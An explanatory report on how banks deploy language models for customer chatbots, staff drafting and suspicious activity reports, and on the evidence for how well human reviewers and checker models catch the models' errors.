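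The bank must hide the report itself and anything that would reveal it exists, but not the underlying transactions, which customers can see on their statements. Drafts, prompts and chat logs can reveal it, so the bank has to protect them like the report. Any supplier that handles them must protect them the same way, which rules out public chatbots.

The most serious risk is that internal and customer-facing tools share the same information. Suppose a customer whose transfers the bank has blocked asks its chatbot why. If the chatbot can read the investigators' notes, it may reveal that the bank has filed a report, because that is the most helpful answer. Instructing it never to mention reports isn't enough, because if it refuses to discuss them only with customers who are the subject of one, the refusal reveals that a report exists. The bank should not give the chatbot access to the notes.

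Employees can leak a money-laundering report in the same way. If the AI platform for relationship managers in the FSB's case studies included money-laundering files, a manager might read in a briefing that the bank had reported the client and accidentally reveal it in conversation.

### One suspicious activity report

Suppose Daniel has an account at an American bank, whose records list him as a part-time waiter. In November 2026, nine people with no apparent connection to him send him nine transfers totalling $46,200. He passes most of each payment on within a day, and by the end of the month he has sent $44,700 abroad in six transfers. Five go to one company and the sixth, for $5,200, goes to another. He keeps $1,500, or about 3%. Daniel looks like a money mule, someone who moves criminals' money through their own account for a commission.

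The bank's software raises an alert, and an investigator has a language model draft the report. The draft gives the date, amount and other party for each of the 15 transfers, which makes 45 facts. It contains perhaps 15 more, such as Daniel's address, his job and the totals. If the model gets each fact right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole draft is correct with a probability of

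0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%

So almost half of such drafts would contain at least one error. The investigator needs to verify:

- the names and account numbers of everyone in the report
- the date, amount and direction of each transfer, and the other party to it
- the totals
- what the draft says Daniel told the bank, and what it says the bank did
- the reasons for suspicion, including whether there's an innocent explanation.

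At 20 seconds per fact, this takes 20 minutes. If the investigator would have needed two hours to write the report, the model still saves a lot of time.

Software can do much of the checking of dates and amounts by comparing the draft with the bank's records. It is less useful for the last two items. A model might write that Daniel "could not explain the payments", because such reports often contain that phrase, even if nobody asked him. That would be a false statement about the investigation, but no transaction record would contradict it. A model asked to draft a report of suspicion will also tend to produce one, even if Daniel was only collecting his friends' shares of a holiday booking.

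In the US, the bank is responsible for reporting suspicious activity. Typically an investigator makes a recommendation, and the officer responsible for anti-money-laundering compliance, or a committee, decides whether to file. No US rule specifically requires a person to read the draft report, but a bank that filed unread reports would find it hard to defend its legally required compliance programme.

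British law is more explicit in requiring a human decision. Employees pass their suspicions to a nominated officer, who must decide from the available information whether there are grounds for each one. A language model can prepare the file, but the officer has to make the decision.

The EU will add another limit from 10 July 2027, when its new money-laundering regulation starts to apply. Banks may use AI in this work, but if an automated process leads to a decision to refuse or end a customer relationship, the decision needs "meaningful human intervention". Customers may ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where a suspicious activity report is concerned, so they can't use these rights to find out about a report.

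Suppose the model invents a transfer. The draft says that Maria Lopes, whose name appears in another customer's file, sent Daniel $4,800. Its $51,000 total includes that amount, so the figures add up, and the bank's investigator would have to compare the draft with the account to find the error. If the bank files the report, Maria's name goes into a database that law enforcement agencies search. Their investigators may ask other banks for her records and look for a payment that never happened. The bank may never notice the error, but if it does, it can file a corrected report.

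Maria can't correct the mistake, because nobody is allowed to tell her about it. A customer who hears a wrong fee from a chatbot can complain, and one who is refused a loan can at least ask why. US law also largely shields banks from lawsuits over their reports. The check before filing therefore matters more than in most customer-facing work, since the person harmed by an error can't catch it.

If the model instead omits the sixth transfer abroad, everything in the draft is true except the total, which is $5,200 too low. But the police never hear about the second company, which might have led them to whoever recruited Daniel. Daniel also appears to have kept $6,700, or about 15%, which hides the small commission typical of a money mule. To find this error, the investigator has to start with the account and check that every relevant transfer is in the draft.

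An omission can also stop a report from being filed. If the model's summary had left out most of the transfers abroad, Daniel might have looked like a waiter whose friends were paying him back, and the investigator might have closed the case. An error in a filed report may come to light when the police follow it up, but usually nobody else reads a closed case, and FinCEN confirmed in October 2025 that banks need not document a decision not to file. Reviewing filed reports won't reveal these omissions, so a bank also has to reopen a sample of the cases it closed.

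## How do banks build a check into the work?

For most uses of language models, the rules leave the design of the check to the bank. The bank decides how much of the text the model writes and when, if ever, an employee reads it. Four designs are common, listed here from the least freedom for the model to the most:

- The model identifies the request, and the bank's software returns approved text.
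- The model writes a draft, and an employee edits and sends it.
- The model answers from approved documents and hands the conversation to an employee in certain situations.
- The model answers alone, and employees later read a sample of its replies.

One chatbot can use several of these checks for different questions. Most published figures come from the banks themselves and measure use or time saved, not errors.

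### Approved answers only

In the most restricted design, the software only has to identify what the customer wants, because employees have already approved every answer it can return.

Bank of America's assistant Erica, launched in 2018, works this way. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* describes what happens when a customer asks to send Jorge $20 for lunch:

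1. The software matches the message to one of more than 700 "intents", the bank's term for approved answers and workflows.
2. It finds Jorge among the customer's contacts and fills in the amount, the account and a note.
3. The customer checks the details and confirms.

The customer therefore checks the payment. Customers can easily spot a wrong amount, and they usually notice if the software misunderstands a question, because the answer is about something else. They are less likely to notice that nobody has opened a dispute if they say "I didn't make this payment" and the software replies with a correct description of the payment.

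Erica, Bank of America's virtual assistant, uses older language software instead of a large language model. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's chief technology and information officer, told American Banker that a large model would be overkill for short requests and that the bank can't be wrong in 2% of what it tells customers.

Approved answers need a lot of upkeep. According to Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025), the bank had updated Erica more than 75,000 times by August 2025, or nearly 30 times a day. The bank also reported three billion interactions and said that more than 98% of users found the information they needed. The interactions apparently include 1.7 billion alerts and suggestions that Erica sent unprompted. The bank doesn't explain how it measured the 98%, and the figure doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

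Wells Fargo uses a large language model to identify what a customer wants. According to VentureBeat, the bank's assistant, Fargo, first turns speech into text. The bank's software then replaces personal data, which a small language model helps find, with placeholders. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 receives the cleaned text and returns only the customer's intent and details such as "savings account". The bank's own systems do everything else, and no employee approves the result. The bank says that no sensitive data reaches Google's model, which is true only if its software finds all the sensitive data in customers' requests.

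Fargo handled 21.3 million interactions in 2023 and 245.4 million in 2024, by the bank's count. The total passed one billion by March 2026 (FF News' *Wells Fargo Reaches Major Digital Milestones* (2026)). These numbers show that the design works at a very large scale, but they don't measure how often the model misunderstands a request.

A bank can also have the model write the text and use other software to fill in the facts. The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes an example from the first round of its sandbox, in which 10 banks tested 15 generative AI projects with feedback from the supervisor. One bank found that product names and similar details in the training data made its model less accurate, so it had the model write placeholders, which its software filled in from a live database. A model that writes "The daily fee is" and then a placeholder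 can't invent the fee, though it can still leave out an exception.

### Drafts that an employee sends

In this design, the model writes a draft from the customer's file or a conversation, and an employee compares it with the source, corrects it and sends it.

Morgan Stanley, for example, introduced a meeting-note tool called Debrief for its financial advisers in June 2024. If the client consents, the tool transcribes the meeting, and a model writes notes, lists what the adviser has promised to do and drafts a follow-up email. The adviser edits the email and decides whether to send it, and the notes go into the client's record. One adviser who tested the tool in the bank's own trial estimated that it saved about half an hour per meeting.

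The check should work better here than in most drafting, because the adviser was at the meeting and can notice an invented promise or a missing one. Memory fades within days, so advisers should check the notes promptly. Checking the notes may matter more than checking the email, because the client will read the email and can object, but might never see the notes. In March 2026, Bank of America's wealth management businesses said they had begun using a similar tool for preparation, notes and follow-up (PYMNTS's *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI*).

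Call centres use a faster version of this design. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Bank of America reuses the technology behind Erica for its employees' tools. During a call, one of these tools, EricaAssist, summarises why the customer is calling, gathers information and recommends what to do next. Bank of America (2026) added generative AI to it in July and says that more than 18,000 employees use it, that guidance appears in under three seconds and that calls are nearly a minute shorter on average. The employee decides what to tell the customer, but has only seconds to check the suggestion while the customer waits.

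Employees can also approve a draft once and reuse it. Merrill, Bank of America's wealth management business, has a library of about 10,000 answers for its advisers. Its staff were testing a model that turns long documents, such as a six-page presentation on handling a dead client's account, into short answers. A person reviews and approves the content. About 23,000 employees use the library each month, so it is worth spending an hour checking a common answer, but a mistake that gets through will reach many of them.

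How the bank presents a draft affects how long it takes to check. In the HKMA's sandbox, one bank had its model write out the steps of a small-business loan assessment so a loan officer could compare each figure with the bank's policy. In another project, the answer began with the title of the source document, and a button opened the exact paragraph. Without such links, an employee has to search the file for every figure and may stop after the first few.

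Banks in the sandbox reported spending 30–80% less time preparing suspicious transaction reports and case narratives. A report that took two hours would now take 24 to 84 minutes. It's unclear whether these times include checking the draft. If they don't, a 20-minute check would use up more than half of the smallest saving and about a fifth of the largest. The banks also said that users rated 86% of outputs favourably, which is encouraging, but users can like a fluent draft without noticing a wrong figure.

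Quality scores can be misleading, as one bank's tests on money-laundering reports show. After the bank trained a model on 1,000 sample narratives, the model's scores on two standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE, rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86 out of 1. Both measure how closely the wording matches a text that a person wrote. Scores this high are unusual for free text and suggest that the reports follow a fairly fixed template. The training clearly taught the model the right style, but an investigator still has to check the names and amounts, because one wrong amount in a 300-word report leaves the other 299 words right and hardly changes the score.

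### Answers with a handover

In this design, the model replies to customers directly, within limits, and passes some conversations to an employee. A typical chatbot works through these steps:

1. Software checks whether the question is on a list of topics that go straight to an employee, such as disputed payments, debt problems or investment advice.
2. A search program looks for relevant passages in approved documents. If it finds none, the chatbot says so and offers an employee.
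3. The model writes a reply from the passages.
4. Another program checks the reply and either releases it or hands the conversation over.
5. The customer can ask for an employee at any point.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) explains that the bank's chatbot, Ceba, can use generative AI to answer some questions using information from the bank's public website. Before the customer sees a generated reply, an automatic check, which the bank calls a groundedness guardrail, compares it with the retrieved text and flags statements that the text doesn't support. Customers can also ask for an employee.

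A handover works best if the employee gets the whole conversation. Otherwise customers have to explain everything twice, and some will give up. Bank of America says that its virtual assistant, Erica, forwards the transcript and that customers don't have to prove their identity again.

Banks often use a confidence score to decide when a model should hand a case to a person. One bank in the sandbox used a model to decide whether search results about a person referred to its customer. The model could answer "relevant", "irrelevant" or "not sure", but it used "not sure" badly because its training data contained few ambiguous cases. The bank set a threshold on the model's calculated probability and sent uncertain cases to compliance experts, whose decisions it used to improve the model. A calculated probability is more reliable than asking a model to write "high" or "low" confidence, because the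 written answer is just more predicted text.

Choosing the threshold means trading employees' time against errors. Suppose a bank tests its chatbot on 10,000 questions and finds 200 wrong replies. If it hands employees the 500 replies with the lowest confidence scores, and 80 of those are wrong, 120 errors still reach customers. If it hands over 2,000, and 150 are wrong, 50 errors reach customers. Employees catch about one error for every six replies they read in the first 500, but one for every 21 in the next 1,500. The remaining 50 errors are the hardest to catch because their confidence scores are high.

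A bank can also reduce randomness in the replies. One in the sandbox set its model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to between 0.1 and 0.3. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results. In the earlier example of a daily fee, the model gave "5" a probability of 40% and "6" a probability of 25%, so without adjustment it would pick "5" 1.6 times as often. At a temperature of 0.2, the ratio becomes

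(0.40 / 0.25)^(1/0.2) = 1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5

If the right fee is £6, the chatbot now gives the wrong fee more consistently. This still helps the bank, because employees find a recurring mistake more easily.

### Who answers the calls that the bot passes on

Handovers only help customers if enough employees are available. Commonwealth Bank misjudged this in July 2025, when it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls (iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union disputed this (People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*). The union said that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones (Information Age).

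The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed its decision. It apologised and admitted that its assessment was wrong. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which summarises the *Australian Financial Review*'s account, reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased.

The bank's own figure would hardly have justified 45 job cuts. It counts a full-time job as 38 hours a week, so 45 jobs provide

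45 × 38 = 1,710 hours a week

To free up that much time, 2,000 calls would have to last about 51 minutes each. If they took 10 minutes each, the saving would be 333 hours, or about nine full-time jobs. Even if employees spent only 60% of their time on calls, the saving would be about 15 jobs. The bank may have expected other savings, such as shorter remaining calls with the bot's help. But a bot is likely to take over the easy calls, which would make the remaining ones longer on average.

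The case doesn't show whether the bot gave wrong answers. The bank still cut jobs after the reversal. Henderson (2026) reports in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* that about 120 further cuts followed a round of roughly 300. Automation directly affected only six of the 43 jobs cut at the bank's subsidiary Bankwest.

A common measure of chatbots, the containment rate, can encourage this mistake. It is the share of inquiries that never reach an employee. Bank of America puts the rate at about 43% for CashPro Chat, its chatbot for business customers, so more than half of inquiries still need a person. A customer who gives up or believes a wrong answer may also count as contained, so a bank should look at complaints and repeat contacts before it reduces its staff.

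### Reading a sample

In the design with the least human control, the model answers alone and employees read some of its replies later. Much of what a chatbot like Ceba does works this way in practice, because nobody reads a reply before it is sent unless something triggers a handover. The bank uses the sampled replies to estimate the error rate and find mistakes it can prevent from recurring, but the review comes too late to protect the customers in those conversations.

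The 3/n rule from the discussion of Hong Kong's early stage applies here too. It comes from solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

for the error rate p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If employees read 3,000 randomly chosen replies and find no errors, the 95% upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That sounds very good, but if the chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day, it still allows 100 wrong ones a day. To support a claim of no more than one wrong reply a day, the bank would need a clean sample of 300,000. At a minute per reply, that is 5,000 hours of reading.

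The bound rises if the sample contains errors, to about 0.26% with three errors in 3,000. The calculation also assumes that employees recognise every error they read. If they recognise only 70%, the bound for an error-free sample of 3,000 is 0.14%.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe errors. Suppose that each day a bank's chatbot tells two customers who are being defrauded to wait for an email, when they should phone the bank immediately. The bank reads a random sample of 500 of the chatbot's 100,000 daily replies, so each mistake has a 0.5% chance of being read. On average it takes 100 days to find one, and by then about 200 customers have received the bad advice. The error rate still looks excellent, because two mistakes in 100,000 replies barely affect it.

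Risk-based sampling concentrates the reading where an error would do the most harm. Software could mark the 2,000 replies a day that concern fraud, disputes, debt or bereavement. If employees read 400 of these and 100 of the others, they read 20% of the marked replies. If the software marks 90% of the dangerous mistakes, they find

2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36 mistakes a day

That is about one every three days, for the same amount of work. A bank also has good reason to mark a reply if it contains an amount of money, if the customer asked the same question twice or if the bank has just changed the model. The bank should also read the conversations behind complaints, since customers have in effect marked those themselves.

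The 100 random readings are still necessary because the software can only mark the risks that somebody thought of. They also keep the estimate of the overall error rate honest. Suppose that in a month employees find 240 errors in 12,000 marked replies (2%) and six in 3,000 others (0.2%). Together they found errors in 1.6% of what they read, but marked replies make up only 2% of the total. The overall error rate is

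0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 0.24%

A manager who reported an error rate of 1.6% would make the chatbot look almost seven times worse than its actual rate of 0.24%. But reporting only 0.24% would hide that customers with the most serious problems get ten times as many wrong answers.

### Checking by a second model

A second model can read every reply, whereas employees can't read them all. One bank in the sandbox used a model to analyse all its case narratives, of which employees had previously covered only a fraction. In October 2025, the HKMA (2025) announced a second round of 27 projects from 20 banks. It planned to use the round partly to study how AI can manage the risks of AI.

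In a simple version, the checker receives the question, the source passages and the reply, and looks for statements that the passages don't support. The software then sends the reply, blocks it or passes it to an employee.

Commonwealth Bank's guardrail catches made-up claims, but it misses replies based on an outdated price list and true sentences that leave out an exception. The bank gives no figures for how many errors the guardrail catches or how often it blocks a good reply.

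Published tests of such checkers show useful but limited accuracy. In 2024, Tang, Laban and Durrett combined several datasets in which people had marked whether a document supported a statement. The best models, including GPT-4, reached a balanced accuracy of roughly 75%, which is the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported statements. Suppose a checker is right 75% of the time on both, and 100 of 10,000 replies are wrong. It flags 75 of the wrong replies, but also

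0.25 × 9,900 = 2,475

correct ones. An employee who reads the flagged replies then finds one error in every 34. Newer models are very likely better. A checker that caught 90% of errors and flagged 2% of correct replies would produce 288 flags, of which 90 were real errors. The number of false alarms matters as much as the share of errors caught, since it determines how much employees have to read.

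General tests of models as judges have had similar results. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when it graded answers to maths questions with basic instructions, it failed in 14 of 20 cases, compared with only three when it was given a reference answer. GPT-4 is an old model, but it still seems true that a bank's checker does much better if it is given the correct fee than if it has to judge whether a reply sounds right.

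Speed is another limit, because a checker in a live chat has to finish before the customer sees the reply. One bank in the sandbox found that a smaller model took about half as long as a larger one from the same family but achieved only around 80% of its performance, so choosing it for speed would weaken the check.

The most serious problem is that two models can make the same mistakes. Suppose a chatbot and a checker, working separately, each get 5% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions, and the checker would catch 95% of the chatbot's errors. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both get wrong is

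p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the model and the checker are each wrong on 5% of replies (p = 5%) and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 (ρ = 0.4), both are wrong on 0.25% + 1.9% = 2.15% of replies. If the checker approves all of those replies, it catches only 57% of the model's errors. The bank would then let through more than eight times as many errors as the 0.25% it would expect from multiplying the two error rates.

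Such correlation is common. In 2025, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were also highly correlated across companies. Buying the checker from a different supplier therefore helps, but the two models can still share many errors.

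One bank's experiment in the sandbox shows how shared errors can distort a test. The bank used a larger model's explanations to train a small model to find investment opportunities in the news. A large model then judged which version of the small model was better, and the bank measured the small model's "hit rate" against a large model's analysis. If the small model copied a misconception that the large model shared, the error counted as a hit. The results show that training made the small model more similar to a large one, but they don't show whether its investment ideas were good.

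A checker adds more protection if it uses different information or a different method. For example, an ordinary program can compare every amount in a reply with the price database, and it isn't prone to the same errors as a language model. The bank should also measure how many of the chatbot's real errors the checker misses, not just how many made-up ones. Employees can do this by reading a random sample of the replies that the checker approved, since reading only the flagged replies wouldn't reveal errors in the approved ones.

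### Choosing a design for each task

A bank can choose among the designs by asking how much harm an error would do, whether it could reverse the error and how many outputs it has to handle. Commonwealth Bank does something similar when it screens planned AI systems. It sends those that need closer oversight to experts and senior managers before development, and the type of independent review depends on the system's risk rating.

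The table applies the three questions to an imaginary British bank.

| Task | Harm from an error | Reversible? | Outputs a day | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch opening hours | A wasted trip | Hardly, but it's minor | 20,000 | The model answers alone; staff read a sample |
| Overdraft fees | A few pounds | Yes, with a refund | 10,000 | The model answers from the price list, with handover |
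| Reports of fraud | Possibly thousands of pounds | Often not | 300 | The model recognises the report; an approved reply and an employee take over |
| Replies to complaints | A lost refund or a wrong decision | Usually | 50 | The model drafts; an employee sends |
| Money-laundering reports | An investigation of an innocent person | Hardly | 40 | The model drafts; an investigator checks and a senior officer decides |

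The total harm depends on the cost of each error as well as the number of errors. Suppose a bank's AI answers 10,000 questions about overdrafts and 300 fraud reports a day, and 1% of the replies in each group are wrong. If each wrong overdraft answer costs a customer £5, the 100 errors cost £500 a day, which the bank can refund. If each wrong reply to a fraud report costs £2,000, the three errors cost £6,000 a day. The bank should therefore assign its employees to the fraud reports before it has anyone read the overdraft answers.

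High volume justifies leaving some outputs unread only if errors cost little or are easy to reverse. Otherwise, the bank should restrict what the model can write. Banks that agree on the risk can choose different restrictions. According to VentureBeat, Citi's head of analytics considered it too risky in 2024 to let language models talk to customers, so the bank used them to assist employees. Wells Fargo let customers use a model but didn't let it write the answers.

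A legal duty overrides this choice. If the law requires a person to approve an investment promotion, the bank can't replace that approval with a check of a sample, even if errors would do little harm.

A bank can change this choice later. It can start with drafts and record employees' corrections. Suppose employees correct 60 of 3,000 draft answers about fees, and 50 of the corrections concern one type of account. The bank could let the model answer questions about the other accounts directly and keep drafts for that one. If the supplier then replaces the model, the bank should go back to drafts for all accounts.

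## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human reviewers catch some of a language model's errors, but they miss many even when they know errors are possible. In a 2025 experiment that closely resembled a bank's drafting work, doctors who checked AI-written replies to patients missed each planted error about 70% of the time. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, airport security, medicine and recruitment, and little comes directly from banks.

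### Why people miss errors

Automation bias can lead people to do something wrong because a machine suggested it, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't point it out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed both effects in 1999 by having students fly a simulated aircraft. Some students had a computer that alerted them to events on the instruments, while others had only the instruments. When the computer failed to report an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

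Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, much of it from aviation, and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. The EU's AI Act nevertheless relies partly on making overseers aware of the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether the law should regulate the risk instead of only requiring awareness of it.

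Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 drafts has good reason to think the next one is fine, so they stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they object. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored employees who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

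Time pressure makes errors harder to catch. People read English at about 240 words a minute, so reading a 300-word letter once takes 75 seconds, not counting time spent on the customer's file. An employee who has to approve one such letter a minute can't finish reading them. Other work also competes for attention. In a 1993 flight simulation, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of its failures, compared with nearly all when monitoring was their only task.

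Omissions are probably the hardest errors to spot, because a reviewer who reads only the draft sees nothing wrong. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. They removed several major causes from some copies. People who saw the shorter diagram should have assigned about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. Car mechanics also failed to notice much of what was missing. A money-laundering investigator who reads a fluent report with one transfer left out is in a similar position.

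### Bank employees and biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house research service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. For the lending test, each received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, and invested them in a project that returned 300. They could then repay the lender as much or as little as they liked, and repaid 108 on average. For the hiring test, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes.
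2. The researchers trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
3. That summer, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

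The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The professionals were still as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German professionals tended to prefer German applicants, Italian professionals tended to prefer Italian ones, and both could override the system to choose the applicant they wanted. Human reviewers can therefore make good recommendations worse, as well as fail to correct bad ones.

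The study does not simply show blind trust in a machine. The EU Policy Lab published two accounts of it. The early one, *Fair decision making* (2024), said that the professionals overseeing the AI largely ignored its advice. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) instead emphasises that they were just as likely to follow either system. Both can be true if they gave each system only modest weight.

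The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the biased, generic model. In the lending test, they earned more if they picked applicants who repaid more, and the generic model predicted performance with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair model. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. Loan officers would probably behave similarly if their bank told them to watch for discrimination but paid them for profitable loans.

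The stakes were only a few euros, and the advice came from simple statistical models, not a language model. The professionals also had no wrong fee or invented payment to find. The results are more relevant to reviewers of loan decisions than to employees who check a letter against a price list.

In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen had online participants predict whether borrowers would repay loans, with help from an algorithm. The participants couldn't reliably judge how accurate the algorithm was, and they didn't adjust their reliance on it to match its performance.

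### Checking what a language model wrote

The experiment with the doctors is the closest to front-end banking work. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 American primary care doctors a simulated inbox with patients' messages and an AI-written draft reply to each. Four drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors missed each error. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and only one addressed all four errors.

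The doctors were qualified people reading short texts in their own field, like a bank employee checking drafts about loans. But the sample was small, and no real patient could be harmed, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, errors were much more common than they would be in a system a bank had approved, which should have made them easier to catch.

Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. Also in 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors whose recommendations were all correct.

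The length of a text also affects how far people trust it. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people tend to overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, and that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when they didn't make it more accurate. A bank that asks its model to justify each statement at length may thus make reviewers more trusting, unless they can check the justification.

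There are few comparable experiments with bank employees, although financial firms share the concern. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* (2025) record that in autumn 2025, members of the Bank's AI discussion group worried about overreliance on language models to summarise documents and research without human accountability.

### Better models and less attentive reviewers

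If reviewers pay less attention as a model improves, they cancel out part of the improvement. The share of drafts that are still wrong after review is

residual error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a bank's reviewers check 10,000 drafts, 2% of which contain an error, and catch 60% of the errors. The bank then switches to a model with an error rate of 0.2%. Errors are now so rare that the reviewers' attention slips, and they catch only 30%. These figures are invented but plausible given the experiments.

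| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 200 | 20 |
| Share caught | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 120 | 6 |
| Errors that get through | 80 | 14 |
| Drafts read per error caught | 83 | 1,667 |

Customers are much better off with the new model because only 14 wrong drafts reach them instead of 80, even though the reviewers have become half as good at catching errors. A bank would be wrong to keep the worse model to keep its employees alert.

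But the review now achieves very little, catching only six of the 20 errors. If each draft takes a minute to check, the review takes 167 hours, or 28 hours per error caught. At £30 an hour, catching each error costs more than £800. That could be good value if each error might send the police to an innocent person, but it is very poor value if a typical error costs a customer £5.

A smaller improvement in the model could even make things worse. With the old model, 0.8% of drafts were wrong after review. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the new model's error rate has to be below

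0.8% / 0.7 ≈ 1.14%

to improve on that. If the error rate fell from 2% to 1.5% and the reviewers relaxed just as much, 105 errors would get through instead of 80. In practice, attention would probably fall less after such a small improvement.

Some evidence suggests that better AI makes people less careful. In a 2022 experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs and assessed them less accurately than those with the worse AI, so the loss of attention outweighed the improvement in the advice.

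Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly "correct" one in 1,000 of the new model's 9,980 good drafts, they create about 10 errors while removing six. A bank needs to count these new errors too, but it won't find them if it checks only the drafts that reviewers approved unchanged.

A manager can't tell what is happening from the number of corrections alone. If corrections fall from 120 to six, the model may have improved, the reviewers may have stopped reading, or both.

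### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some emphasise that officials may depart from the software's advice, and others require a person's involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence contradicts this.

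Green argues that policies requiring human review do harm if reviewers can't catch the errors. They make it easier for an agency to adopt tools it should have rejected, because the agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, blame can fall on the person who approved the output instead of on those who built the system or chose to use it. Elish had described this danger in 2019, calling such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the impact of a crash.

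Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

Green's argument applies quite well to banks. A project team that can't get a chatbot's error rate below 2% may win approval by promising that an employee will read every reply. If the chatbot later misquotes a loan rate, the bank remains liable to the customer, but it may discipline the employee who approved 600 replies that day. The last part of Green's proposal fits banks less well, since private companies don't usually ask for public approval of their software. A bank's board or an independent risk team could demand the same evidence instead.

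The main reply to Green is that the experiments often test people under poor conditions. A check can work if reviewers have time, authority, evidence and incentives, and there is some support for most of these.

The best example of how evidence helps reviewers comes from child welfare. In 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused an algorithm to miscalculate some families' risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. A bank reviewer with the price list and the customer's account open has a similar advantage over one who sees only the AI's draft.

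Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested incentives in another flight simulation in 2000 and found less automation bias among participants they held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Having enough time also seems to help, since people in the 1993 simulation caught nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do. There is less experimental evidence that authority helps, though the Joint Research Centre's participants did ask when they were allowed to override.

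In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. This suggests using human reviewers where they have information the model lacks. A loan officer, for example, may know that a borrower's biggest customer has just closed, but is unlikely to be better than software at comparing 60 amounts. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending, also considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases.

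The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mostly stresses how often oversight fails, but it too readily counts as a success the millions of users who have easily spotted ChatGPT's mistakes. Their experience shows that people can catch errors but not how reliably they do so, because nobody can count the mistakes those users believed.

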